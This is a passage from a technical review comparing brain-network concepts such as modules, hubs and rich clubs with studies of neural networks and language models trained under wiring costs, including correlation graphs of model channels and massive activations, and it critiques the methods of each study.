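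Tasks in one domain often share vocabulary or a template, which could produce overlap without any common reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format with two worked examples. Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways and found that belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for each measure. They also tested GPT-2, in which language was separate from the rest but the three kinds of reasoning were hardly separate from one another. That suggests the prompts alone don't create the groups. But GPT-2 is a limited control because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a reasoning pair, which left little for the attribution method to detect.

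### Bhandari and colleagues: skills without sharp localisation

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reached a different conclusion about three models of the Llama 2 type, each with about 7 billion parameters. They started with 53 skills from cognitive science, such as working memory, planning and empathy, and 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They used GPT-3.5 to list the skills that each question required. For each set of questions, they then pruned the least important weights and recorded the share of each weight matrix that remained. They call each matrix a module, and each model has 224 of them, seven in each of 32 layers.

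They combined the two sets of results into a score bᵢₖ for how much skill i relies on matrix k. The edge between two matrices k and l is then

Pₖₗ = Σᵢ bᵢₖ bᵢₗ

Two matrices have a strong edge if the same skills rely on both. Likewise, two skills have a strong edge if they rely on the same matrices.

The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills, but the communities of skills did not match the standard categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, which is no better than chance. Bhandari and colleagues then trained only the matrices in one community, on questions that suited its skills. Accuracy was no higher than when they trained a random set of the same size, and training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

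The random sets were not very different from the communities, though. The researchers built each set by replacing every matrix in a community with one of the same type from one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may well have similar functions. The communities' failure to outperform these sets is therefore weak evidence against specialisation.

Bhandari and colleagues, citing Shanahan's 2012 paper, compare their models to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which they say specialised regions depend heavily on each other. The comparison is loose, because the pigeon forebrain that Shanahan and colleagues mapped has distinct modules joined by a few hubs.

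### Why the two studies disagree

The results are compatible because the studies use different nodes. Han and colleagues found that the domains use different neurons in the same layers. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one MLP matrix holds weights for 11,008 neurons. If arithmetic and social reasoning relied on entirely different neurons in one layer, both would still need the same matrix, and Bhandari and colleagues would record no separation.

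The tasks differ too. Han and colleagues designed narrow tasks and changed one detail at a time, which isolates the neurons that respond to that detail. An exam question may require reading, recall and reasoning together, and GPT-3.5's list of skills is only a guess about what the model does to answer it. If the labels are vague, skills would seem to overlap even if the model keeps them separate. The models also differ in size and age, but nobody has applied both methods to the same model, so the effect of those differences is unknown.

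Neither study shows that the groups are structural modules. Han and colleagues measured which neurons different tasks share, not how strongly the neurons are connected, so their language and formal-reasoning neurons could have few or many connections to each other. The edges in Bhandari and colleagues' graph also represent shared use, not connections.

### Units that might join the modules

Neither study identifies any connector hubs. Han and colleagues call a neuron "shared" if it ranks among the most important for two or more domains, and they plot the number of shared neurons in each layer. Shared neurons are reasonable candidates for connector hubs, but a neuron that helps format the answer in both arithmetic and physics could count as shared without passing any information between the two domains. Han and colleagues also leave out attention heads, which could carry information from one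 group of neurons to another. They leave to future work how language neurons pass information to reasoning neurons.

Bhandari and colleagues come closer to a test, because they calculate participation coefficients for their matrices. Most lie between 0.6 and 1, so nearly every matrix has edges to several communities. One would expect similar values in a dense graph with no connector hubs. A node that spreads its edges evenly over n communities has a coefficient of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four communities.

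Wang's map is better suited to finding connector hubs because its edges are routes that information could take. Heads in the first two layers mostly broadcast, meaning that many later heads read their output, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive. The architecture partly explains this division, since heads in the first layer have no earlier heads to read from and heads in the last layer have no later heads to write to. Any head that both gathers and broadcasts would therefore have to be in a layer between the first and the last.

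## Networks trained under wiring costs

A long nerve fibre takes more material to build than a short one, uses more energy and delivers its signals later. Units in ordinary artificial networks have no positions, so their connections have no length and none of these drawbacks. This may be one reason Filan and colleagues found only weak structural modules in trained image classifiers. Several research groups have penalized long connections during training to see whether modules, hubs or both develop.

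### A penalty on weight, distance and communicability

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues introduced the spatially embedded recurrent network in 2023. The units of a recurrent network connect to one another, so the graph of their weights can contain triangles. Achterberg explained the aim in a University of Cambridge news release, saying that a brain has to solve problems while using as little energy as possible, and that considering both goals together may show why brains look the way they do.

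Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, describe the design and extend it. They place 100 units on a regular grid in a box of 5 × 5 × 4 positions and train the network to minimise

L = L_task + γ Σᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here L_task is the error on the task, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and γ sets the size of the penalty. The last factor, cᵢⱼ, is their communicability, which measures how easily a signal could get from one to the other by any route. To calculate it, one first divides each weight by the square root of the two units' strengths, aᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| / √(sᵢsⱼ), which stops a few very large weights from dominating. The communicability matrix is the exponential of the result:

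C = e^A = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

Each power of A covers routes of one length. For example, the entry for i and j in A³ adds up all three-step routes between them. The factorials make longer routes count for less.

The eight-node graph from earlier shows what this factor does. If every weight is 1, two ordinary nodes in the same group have a communicability of 0.48, because they share an edge and several short detours. A and B, the two ends of the only bridge between the groups, have a communicability of 0.28. If the two edges are equally long, the penalty on the bridge is therefore 58% of the penalty on the edge inside the group. A penalty on distance alone would be the same for both. Aslan and Nitschke (2025) write in *Paying the Price for Reach* that the full penalty discourages connections that are at once long, strong and part of highly communicable pathways.

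This should favour a few long links between otherwise separate modules. It gives no obvious reason to expect a rich club, because two linked hubs in a dense core are also connected by many detours through the other hubs. Dividing by the hubs' strengths partly offsets this.

### Modules with and without a charge for distance

Sheeran and colleagues compared this penalty with a plain sparsity penalty, γ Σᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|, which depends on weight but not on distance. For each penalty they trained 1,000 ordinary networks and 100 spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values, at gradually increasing values of γ. The ordinary networks were shown a goal in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps, had to retain it for another 10, and then chose whichever of two options was closer to it. The spiking networks had to recognise spoken digits in English and German. The analysis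 covers ordinary networks that could exceed 90% accuracy and spiking networks that could exceed 45%. Guessing would give 25% and 5%, respectively.

Modularity rose during training under both penalties and ended higher in the spatially embedded networks. The baseline networks also became more modular, so some modules form without a distance penalty.

Sheeran and colleagues found a clearer difference in the Shannon entropy of the weights, which is high when a network spreads its weight evenly and low when a few connections hold most of it. The most modular spatial networks had low entropy, whereas modular baseline networks had high entropy. They conclude that space permits only a narrow range of modular layouts. Entropy alone can't establish this, because it doesn't depend on which units the weights connect. Shuffling a unit's weights among its partners would leave it unchanged. Comparing weight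 with distance is a more direct test. Among the connections of a spatially embedded network, the correlation between the two was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, so distance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the final weights.

According to Sheeran and colleagues, spatially embedded networks also develop mixed selectivity, in which one unit responds to several task variables. Such a unit might combine information from different modules, but it could also respond to several variables because the input layer sends every variable to every unit.

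The modules appear with more than one task and network size. Aslan and Nitschke applied the same penalty to networks of 50, 100 and 200 units that learned which foods were safe to eat in which season. Modularity and small-world structure increased with the penalty, and strengths of 0.05 to 0.10 produced both without reducing accuracy. At higher strengths, accuracy fell most sharply in the largest network.

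However, penalizing distance doesn't increase every kind of brain-like structure. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks of 128 neurons that could learn their neurons' positions on a plane. Signals between distant neurons took longer to arrive, so distance could be useful even when it was penalized. Networks with a penalty on weight times distance reached the highest modularity, but clustering was higher in networks with a penalty on weight alone, even when their neurons had no positions. At the strongest penalty, the networks without a distance penalty could lose all their recurrent connections without losing accuracy, so the structure of those connections didn't matter for the task.

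*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* notes that earlier studies needed an additional regularisation or optimisation technique alongside a connection cost to produce modules. Mészáros and colleagues did not use communicability, but they allowed the neurons to change position.

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, also penalised only connection weight times length. They placed 131 units at random points on a circle and allowed fewer than 10% of the possible connections. During training, they repeatedly removed connections and added new ones, favouring short connections. In networks trained to recognise human activities, modularity and clustering rose with the penalty, then fell when it became too high. Accuracy peaked at about the same penalty strengths. When Zhang and colleagues placed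 the units at the positions of neurons in a roundworm or a sea squirt larva, a moderate penalty produced connection lengths similar to the animal's.

Some of this structure comes from the growth rule. If units on a circle connect mostly to their neighbours, the graph resembles the ring that a Watts–Strogatz graph starts from and is highly clustered before any learning. Growing connections by the same rule without a task would show how much structure the task adds.

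Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the modules had different functions by removing them one at a time. The damage varied more from activity to activity, and from module to module, in networks trained with the wiring penalty. But module size could explain this difference. The networks trained without the penalty split into more modules, which must have been smaller on average, and removing fewer units probably does less damage. It would be more convincing to compare removing each module with removing a random group of the same number of units.

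Brain-inspired modular training also places units in space and penalizes long connections. An experiment with this method supports a link between structure and function. According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, recurrent networks normally divide a set of cognitive tasks among functional clusters, but their wiring has no matching clusters. With this training method, units with similar functions also ended up close together and interconnected.

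### Hubs and a rich club

Modules are only part of a connective core, and most of these studies did not look for hubs. Zhang and colleagues leave connector hubs to future work.

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* measured something closer to a rich club. It placed 312 units at the positions of real neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and compared eleven kinds of network, training each one 20 times on three decision tasks. Some networks started from random weights, while others started from weights based on how the mouse's neurons had fired together. The study then built a graph from the strongest 10% of connections and calculated its assortativity, the correlation between the degrees of the two nodes on each edge. A positive value means that well-connected units tend to link to each other. Four of the eleven kinds show the main differences:

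| Starting weights | Penalty | Accuracy on the three tasks | Modularity (Q) | Small-world index (σ) | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Weight | 62.5%, 50%, 50% | About 0.1 | About 1 | About 0 |
| Random | Weight × distance × communicability | 62.8%, 81.2%, 93.9% | 0.4–0.5 | 1.5–2.5 | 0.4–0.5 |
| From neuron activity | Weight × distance × communicability | 91.7%, 86.5%, 94.8% | 0.4–0.5 | 1.5–2.5 | Negative |
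| From neuron activity | Weight × distance, plus a term that matches communicability to the mouse's | 98.5%, 88.0%, 95.1% | Lower | About 1 | Negative |

Well-connected units linked to each other in the second kind of network, but in the two most accurate kinds they linked mainly to poorly connected units. Assortativity is an average over all edges, so a network with negative assortativity could still contain a small rich club, and one with positive assortativity could lack one, for instance if units of middling degree link to each other.

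Hubs can also form without a wiring cost. *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks* (2024) describes a spiking network of 100 neurons that learned two stimuli that shared eight neurons. Two modules formed, and the eight shared neurons became hubs in both. When the network later recalled the stimuli spontaneously, the hubs sometimes fired with one of the modules and sometimes alone. These hubs link modules as connector hubs do, but the experimenters determined which neurons would be hubs by making the stimuli overlap.

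*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (Beyh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence of a rich club. The networks have 100 units, one for each region in a map of the left half of the human cortex. Input enters through 14 visual regions, and output comes from 27 regions of the default-mode network, a group of association areas. The network must remember a stimulus and respond only when the same one reappears. The training penalty decreases as the correlation between the weights and the closeness of the regions rises, and increases with the overall size of the weights.

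Beyh and colleagues took the 59 units that handle neither input nor output and built a graph from the strongest fifth of the connections among them, ignoring sign. They tracked this graph through the last phase of training in 100 networks. The best-connected units gained connections, and the rich-club coefficient, normalised by 1,000 degree-preserving random graphs, rose before the networks mastered the task. Clustering also increased, and the average participation coefficient dropped at first, then rose. In networks with the same restrictions on input and output but no geometry, clustering and participation also increased early on, but much of that structure disappeared as the networks became accurate.

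The penalty itself may have produced some of the rich club. Closeness is negative for regions farther apart than average, so the penalty is lowest when the weights between such regions are negative, with the most negative weights between the most distant regions. The graph ignores sign, so these weights count as strong long connections. The penalty can therefore reward long connections, which Beyh and colleagues describe as emerging despite their high cost. Regions at the edges of the map have many distant partners, so this effect alone could make them hubs and link them to each other.

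The task also seems to contribute, because the rich club grew while the weights were becoming less similar to the geometry. Applying the same measures to the closeness values alone, without a trained network, would help separate the two influences.

Even if the rich club is real, it isn't known to be a connective core. The participation coefficient is an average over all 59 units, so it doesn't show whether the hubs join different modules. Leaving out the input and output regions hides any role the hubs have in connecting them. Beyh and colleagues also didn't remove the hubs to see which abilities the network would lose.

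### Does the topology itself help?

Zhang and colleagues found that penalizing connections for their length improved accuracy in four types of recurrent network and on several data sets, including in comparisons with penalties on weight alone. They suggest that the geometry narrows the search for good weights. If so, the distance penalty could help the network learn even if the resulting graph had no advantage over another graph of the same density.

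In Beyh and colleagues' experiment, the networks without spatial restrictions had the highest average accuracy, at 92.0%. Those with restricted input and output reached 74.3%, and adding the cortical geometry raised this to 75.9%. Under those restrictions, the geometry also cut the training needed from about 21,200 rounds to 11,700, but the unrestricted networks needed only about 4,000.

The mouse-cortex study is evidence against a simple link between topology and accuracy. The study's last network type in the table was at least as accurate as the others, although it was neither a small world nor strongly modular. Networks on an artificial grid with the full communicability penalty were small worlds but did no better than chance on two of the three tasks.

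The low scores of some networks may have more to do with the size of the penalty than with topology. The study used the same multiplier, 0.3, for every penalty on the weights, but the penalties differ greatly in scale. In an evenly connected network of 312 units, the communicability between two units is about 0.006, so multiplying the penalty by it makes the penalty nearly 200 times weaker, before accounting for distance. The plain penalty may have been too strong for a network with random starting weights to learn. Penalty size can't explain why the networks in the last row succeeded, because their penalty also left out communicability, so their starting weights evidently helped.

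It is less clear why those starting weights were useful. Accuracy was just as high after the researchers permuted the weights, but it fell when they kept the positions of the nonzero weights and drew new values from the same distribution. These results would be consistent if the permutation only renumbered the neurons, which would preserve the initial graph's structure. The paper describes the permutation as breaking the match between weights and positions, but also as disrupting the assignment of weights to pairs of neurons, which would change the graph.

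Connectome-constrained training fixes a network's graph to an animal's wiring diagram, then trains the network's parameters. An example is Dhiman's fly network, which lost its advantage over a random graph when both started from the same untrained weights. Dhiman also compared it with five degree-preserving rewired graphs, using three random starts for each. After five training steps, the average error was 0.516 for the fly's wiring and 0.517 for the rewired graphs, a difference well within the variation between runs.

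The networks had probably learned almost nothing yet, so this result doesn't show that the fly's wiring is useless for learning. They had to report one of six evenly spaced directions of motion as a pair of coordinates. If the error is averaged over both coordinates, as is usual, a network that always answered (0, 0) would have an error of 0.5, slightly lower than that of either network. Dhiman stopped training after ten steps at most and tested only one task. The networks also had just 734 trainable parameters, shared among 1.5 million connections, so training couldn't adjust connections individually. Small-world and ring-shaped controls might have helped identify which features of the wiring matter, but their calculations failed before Dhiman could compare them.

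A better test would start with a graph that developed under a wiring cost and rewire it while preserving each unit's degree and, as far as possible, the lengths of its connections. Both graphs would then be given new weights from the same distribution and trained until their accuracy stopped improving. Repeating this with different weight assignments would separate the effect of wiring from that of weight placement, as Bertamini and colleagues did for brain networks.

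## Correlation networks of language model neurons

A brain scanner can't follow signals along individual nerve fibres, so neuroscientists often build a graph of the brain from its activity. If the blood-oxygen levels of two regions rise and fall together during a scan, the regions have high functional connectivity, whether or not a fibre joins them. Several research groups now apply this method to language models, treating the tokens of a text as moments in time:

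1. Run the model on a text and record the value xᵢ(t) of every unit i at every token t.
2. Calculate the Pearson correlation between every two units i and j, where x̄ᵢ is the average of xᵢ over the text:

rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)(xⱼ(t) − x̄ⱼ) / √( Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)² · Σₜ (xⱼ(t) − x̄ⱼ)² )

3. Use the correlations as edge weights, or keep only the pairs above a threshold.
4. Analyse the graph of one text, or average the graphs of many texts first.

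The correlation is 1 if the two units always move together, −1 if they always move in opposite directions, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It compares only two units at a time and does not measure synergy, the information that units provide only jointly.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, made such graphs for models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families with up to 14 billion parameters. They used about 10,000 texts per model, each 256 to 1,024 tokens long, and made a separate graph for every text. They use "neurons" to mean the channels of the residual stream at one layer, so each GPT-2 Small graph has 768 nodes and leaves out the MLP neurons.

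Rotating the residual stream wouldn't affect a model's behaviour, but it would change the correlations between channels, which are the graph's nodes. For any one text, there is a rotation after which no two channels correlate, so the graph has no edges. Training seems to make individual channels special, but the graph still depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on what the model computes.

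### Predicting perplexity from correlations

Zheng and colleagues first asked whether the graph of a text reveals how well the model predicts that text. The usual measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers trained small separate models, called probes, to predict perplexity, some from the correlation matrix and others from the channels' activations. The table shows R², the share of the variation between texts that the predictions explain, for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. It also includes two other tasks, predicting when an artist made a work and predicting where a place is.

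| What the probe predicts | R² from activations | R² from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the text | 0.39–0.43 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Year of an artwork | 0.29–0.46 | 0.43–0.55 |
| Location of a place | 0.51–0.64 | 0.57–0.71 |

Removing the weakest 90% of edges only slightly reduced how well the correlations predicted perplexity. With only 1% of the edges left, R² was still above 0.6. Graphs from the middle layers gave the best predictions.

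The comparison favours the correlations, because 768 channels have 294,528 pairs. In the tasks about artworks and places, the activation probes received only an average for each channel, which discards variation from token to token. Text length may also help the correlation probe predict perplexity. Correlations are noisier in short texts, and models usually predict long texts better because they have more context. A probe trained only on the number of tokens would show how much of the 0.9 comes from length.

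The high R² also doesn't mean that the model uses these correlations. No component of a transformer calculates how two channels correlate over a whole text. The correlations are a by-product of the model's activity and can reveal something about that activity without affecting it.

### Hubs that recur in every text

To find hubs in Qwen2.5-0.5B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues averaged each model's graphs over all texts and picked the 50 channels with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were also among the top 50 in every text. The smaller model has 896 channels, so a channel picked at random would be in the top 50 for only about 6% of texts. They call the stable hubs a default network, by analogy with the connectivity that persists in the human brain across tasks.

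They never define degree, though. Every channel has a correlation with every other, so before thresholding all channels have the same number of edges. Degree could mean the sum of a channel's correlations, the sum of their absolute values, or the number above some threshold. Under the first definition, positive and negative correlations can cancel, as they can when strength is calculated from signed weights.

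In five Qwen2.5 models, they then set the top 1% of channels in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Accuracy fell by 45.4% in the smallest model and by 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8% in the larger ones. Zeroing random channels lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

These losses are almost certainly shares of the original accuracy rather than percentage points, though Zheng and colleagues don't say which. In another of their experiments, zeroing the quarter of channels with the lowest degree in the 1.5-billion-parameter model cut accuracy by 11.73%, to just over 51%. If the losses are relative, the model started at about 58%, and the 57.5% loss left it at 25%, the score for guessing. If they are percentage points, it started at about 63% and ended near 5%, far below guessing.

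If all five models ended up guessing, they must have started at accuracies between 46% and 83%, which is plausible for their sizes. In that case, the 14-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy because it started higher, and the trend toward larger losses in larger models is not evidence that they depend more on their hubs.

A fall to guessing also doesn't identify a connective core, because a model that guesses on everything has lost its simple abilities as well as the capacity to combine them. Zeroing may also exaggerate the harm. If a channel's value is always far from zero, later layers will have adapted to that value, and zeroing the channel gives them input unlike any they received in training. Han and colleagues found much smaller losses when they set MLP neurons to their average activation, and the same control would be useful here.

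### Could the first token create the hubs?

A channel can't become a hub in these graphs merely by having a high variance, because the correlation formula divides each channel by its own variation. But a few extreme values at the same token can make unrelated channels correlate. Language models often have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few channels at a few tokens, commonly the first. Suppose two channels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, except that both have the value M at the first of T tokens. Their correlation is then approximately

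r = (M²/T) / (1 + M²/T)

With 512 tokens and M = 50, r is 0.83, although the channels are uncorrelated over the other 511 tokens. Every text has a first token, so the same channels would be hubs in every text. The correlation also depends on T, which would give a probe another way to infer the length of the text.

Zheng and colleagues include the first token in their formula, which may explain some of their hubs but perhaps not all, since massive activations usually affect only a handful of channels and the stable set has nearly 40. Zeroing the channels with the highest activations lowered accuracy by at least 20%, but zeroing the hubs did more damage in every model, so the two sets can't be identical. The paper doesn't report how much they overlap. In the smallest model, 1% of channels is only nine, so a difference of one or two could matter a great deal. Recomputing the graphs without the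 first few tokens would be an easy check.

The graphs vary little between exam subjects. Zheng and colleagues averaged the correlation matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B for each of ten subjects, and every pair of averages correlated at more than 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering were the most alike, at over 0.98, while their correlations with law were below 0.95. A core could keep the same edges and still carry different content each time, but these graphs can't show whether the hubs carry any content.

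### Networks from independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, another method from brain imaging, identifies groups of units instead of pairs. It treats a set of recordings as a mixture, X = AS, where S contains a few statistically independent sources and A gives the strength of each source in each recording. It estimates A and S from X alone. In a language model, researchers call the units that one source strongly affects a functional network.

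In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Their "neurons" are the numbers that each MLP block adds to the residual stream, so these too correspond to channels. The team extracted ten template networks from a large group of texts, then looked for similar networks in individual news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematical problems and computer programs. A network matched a template if the units they shared made up more than 20% of all the units in the two combined. Two networks of equal size would have to share more than a third of their units to match.

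GPT-2 had 2,716 matches across all templates and types of text, Qwen2.5-3B had 648 and ChatGLM3-6B had only 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide processing among more and finer networks, which ten components can't capture in a short text. A simpler reading is that the stable networks of GPT-2 have no clear counterpart in ChatGLM3-6B.

They also report that masking certain key networks, typically less than 2% of the neurons, severely impairs a model, and that keeping only the right networks, less than a tenth of the neurons, preserves its performance. The damage from masking resembles the damage from zeroing Zheng and colleagues' hubs. It may have the same cause, because an analysis that keeps only a few components tends to favour the units with the largest variation unless the researcher first puts all units on the same scale.

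In a later study, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), the same group did rescale every neuron. They analysed the neurons inside the MLP blocks, layer by layer, and pruned those that belonged to no network. At a pruning rate of 20%, Vicuna-7B's perplexity rose from 11.3 to 16.4, and its average accuracy on six tests fell from 59.2% to 54.2%. If a tenth of the neurons were enough in general, removing a fifth should have barely changed these scores. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of a neuron, so the earlier result may hold only under the conditions of the earlier study.

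Choosing what to keep by network membership also wasn't much better than using simpler criteria. FLAP, which scores channels by how much they fluctuate, left Vicuna-7B with an average accuracy of 52.8% at the same pruning rate. The comparison leaves out a correction that can be added to both methods.

In a third study, *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used functional networks to detect whether one model derives from another. They compared the activity of 64 networks in each model and took the highest average correlation among the 4,096 possible pairs. It was 0.95 for LLaMA2-7B and its chat version and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version, while models from different families lacked this consistency. The networks seem to depend heavily on how each family was built and trained. If every capable language model needed the same core, one might expect more agreement between families,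 although this method could miss a core that had the same function but different activity.

### Sparse features in Gemma 3

Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet looked for small-world structure or modularity. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, looked for both in two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They used transcoders to describe each MLP layer as 16,384 sparse features and built a graph for each layer from the features' joint activity over a million tokens of educational web text. They report that both models have small-world structure, modular communities, scale-free hubs and a mismatch between structural and functional connectivity, and that the resemblance to the cortex is quantitative. But their abstract gives no values for these measures and mentions neither a null model nor a rich-club coefficient.

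Some features could be hubs simply because they are active often. In a million tokens, two unrelated features that are each active on 10% of tokens will coincide about 10,000 times, while two that are each active on 0.1% will coincide about once. If edges count coincidences, the most common features will become hubs and link to each other. Correlations avoid this problem, but a feature active on 1% of tokens can't have a correlation above about 0.10 with one active on 0.01%, even if the rarer feature is active only when the more common one is. Keeping only correlations above a threshold would then separate common features from rare ones, which could look like modular structure.

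*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) removes every feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens, because these tend to be too generic to interpret. Hubs that remain after this filter would be more interesting than those it removes.

Even a hub with a clear meaning would not relay signals within its own layer, because all features of an MLP layer read the residual stream at the same stage and none sends output to another. Deng and Jin also examine the coupling between layers, which they describe as directed, broadcast and focused at different depths. This coupling is closer to the function of a connective core, but joint activity in two layers can still come from a shared input.

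### Clustering without wiring

Correlation creates triangles even when the wiring has none. Suppose one hub drives ten other units, which have no connections to each other, and each of the ten has a correlation of 0.8 with the hub. Any two of them will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because both follow the hub. If the threshold is 0.6, every pair of the eleven units gets an edge. The wiring is a star, with a clustering coefficient of 0, but the correlation graph has a coefficient of 1. The hub also can't be identified by its number of edges, because all eleven units now have ten.

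When correlations are strong enough, triangles become unavoidable. If unit i has a correlation of r with both j and l, the correlation between j and l must be at least 2r² − 1. At r = 0.87, this minimum is 0.51, regardless of how the units are connected.

In neuroscience, Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012) showed in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random graphs. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012) found a strong bias towards small-world results even in systems with random connections. *Spurious modular structure in functional brain networks* (2018), a researcher's blog post, quotes a study that attributes most or all of the small-world effect in a set of brain data to this bias. The same bias applies to the graphs of attention heads that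 Huang and colleagues built from correlations.

Degree-preserving rewiring removes the triangles that correlation forces on the real graph, so the real graph looks unusually clustered by comparison. A fair null model has to produce random correlation matrices. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) presents a model that does this while keeping each node's total correlation, so it also allows for hubs.

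Researchers can also try to remove the indirect correlations. The partial correlation between j and l, after allowing for i, is

r(jl | i) = (rⱼₗ − rᵢⱼrᵢₗ) / √( (1 − rᵢⱼ²)(1 − rᵢₗ²) )

In the star, this is (0.64 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0, so the false edges disappear. Controlling for all other units at once requires more tokens than units, unless one adds further assumptions. A single text of at most 1,024 tokens is too short for the 5,120 channels of Qwen2.5-14B, but a researcher could combine many texts. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) consider thresholding the most widespread method, but one with multiple problems. They review other alternatives to it in *Introduction to correlation networks*.

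### Do correlated heads have strong connections?

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, directly compared correlations with weights, using attention heads as nodes. They measured the size of each head's output at every token in a large sample of text, then correlated these sizes between heads. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, which acts like the hub in the star and greatly inflates their correlations. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of each head's activity that follows the size of the stream. Heads in the same layer were still strongly correlated.

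Li and colleagues then estimated from the weights how strongly each head could influence each later one. Across all such pairs, the correlation between this estimate and the functional connectivity was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the first third of Pythia-160M, where the weights accounted for 16% of the variation in functional connectivity. The match is weak partly because the estimate, unlike Wang's coupling coefficient, doesn't adjust for the overall size of the weight matrices, so a head with large weights seems to have strong connections to everything.

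The model's design also affects the correlations. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention heads come in groups of four that share key and value weights. Two heads in the same group had an average absolute correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.18 for heads in different groups of the same layer. A search for communities in this graph will therefore partly recover groupings that were built into the model.

Training also affects how well correlations reflect the functions of heads in GPT-2 Small. Earlier research had identified 26 heads with seven roles in working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Li and colleagues divided all 144 heads into communities using only their correlations, then scored how well the communities matched these roles on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 for an untrained copy and an average of about 0.17 when they shuffled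 the roles among the 26 heads. Correlations can therefore help identify heads with related functions, even though they are a poor guide to which heads exchange information.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop submission without experiments of its own, proposes a more direct way to measure that exchange. It would replace the activity of one head, measure the effect on others, and use the size of the effect as a directed edge. The random comparison graphs would keep the order of the layers and the number of edges between each pair of layers. A rich club would count as evidence only if its members were also unusually important on prompts not used to build the graph.

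## Massive activations, super weights and outlier features

The hub channels of the last section came from correlations. Other researchers have looked simply for extreme numbers inside language models, and the units they found are even more fragile. Setting four values in the residual stream to zero, or one single weight, can reduce a model with 7 billion parameters to guessing. No other known units do so much harm for their number, which makes them obvious candidates for hubs. They come in three kinds:

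| Name | What it is | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature | A channel of the residual stream with large values | Many tokens and many layers |
| Massive activation | One enormous value in the residual stream | A few fixed channels, at one or a few tokens |
| Super weight | One weight that the model can't do without | The matrix with which an MLP block, usually an early one, writes to the residual stream |

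### Outlier features

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied outlier features because they wanted to store models as 8-bit numbers. One very large value stretches the range the 8 bits must cover, so many small values are rounded to zero. They counted a channel as an outlier feature if it had values of at least 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 such values, all in the same six channels.

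Zeroing the outlier features (at most seven channels) raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by 0.1%. Almost all outlier values in a channel have the same sign, so the channel's average is far from zero. Zeroing may therefore exaggerate the harm, as it may for the hub channels found by correlation.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, replaced a different set of values, which they call massive activations, with either zero or their average. An activation is massive if its size exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median in the same layer. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 activations per layer, and at most four of them are massive. These are in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about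 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The model also has ten outlier features by Dettmers and colleagues' definition, none of them in these two channels.

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual:

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
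|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

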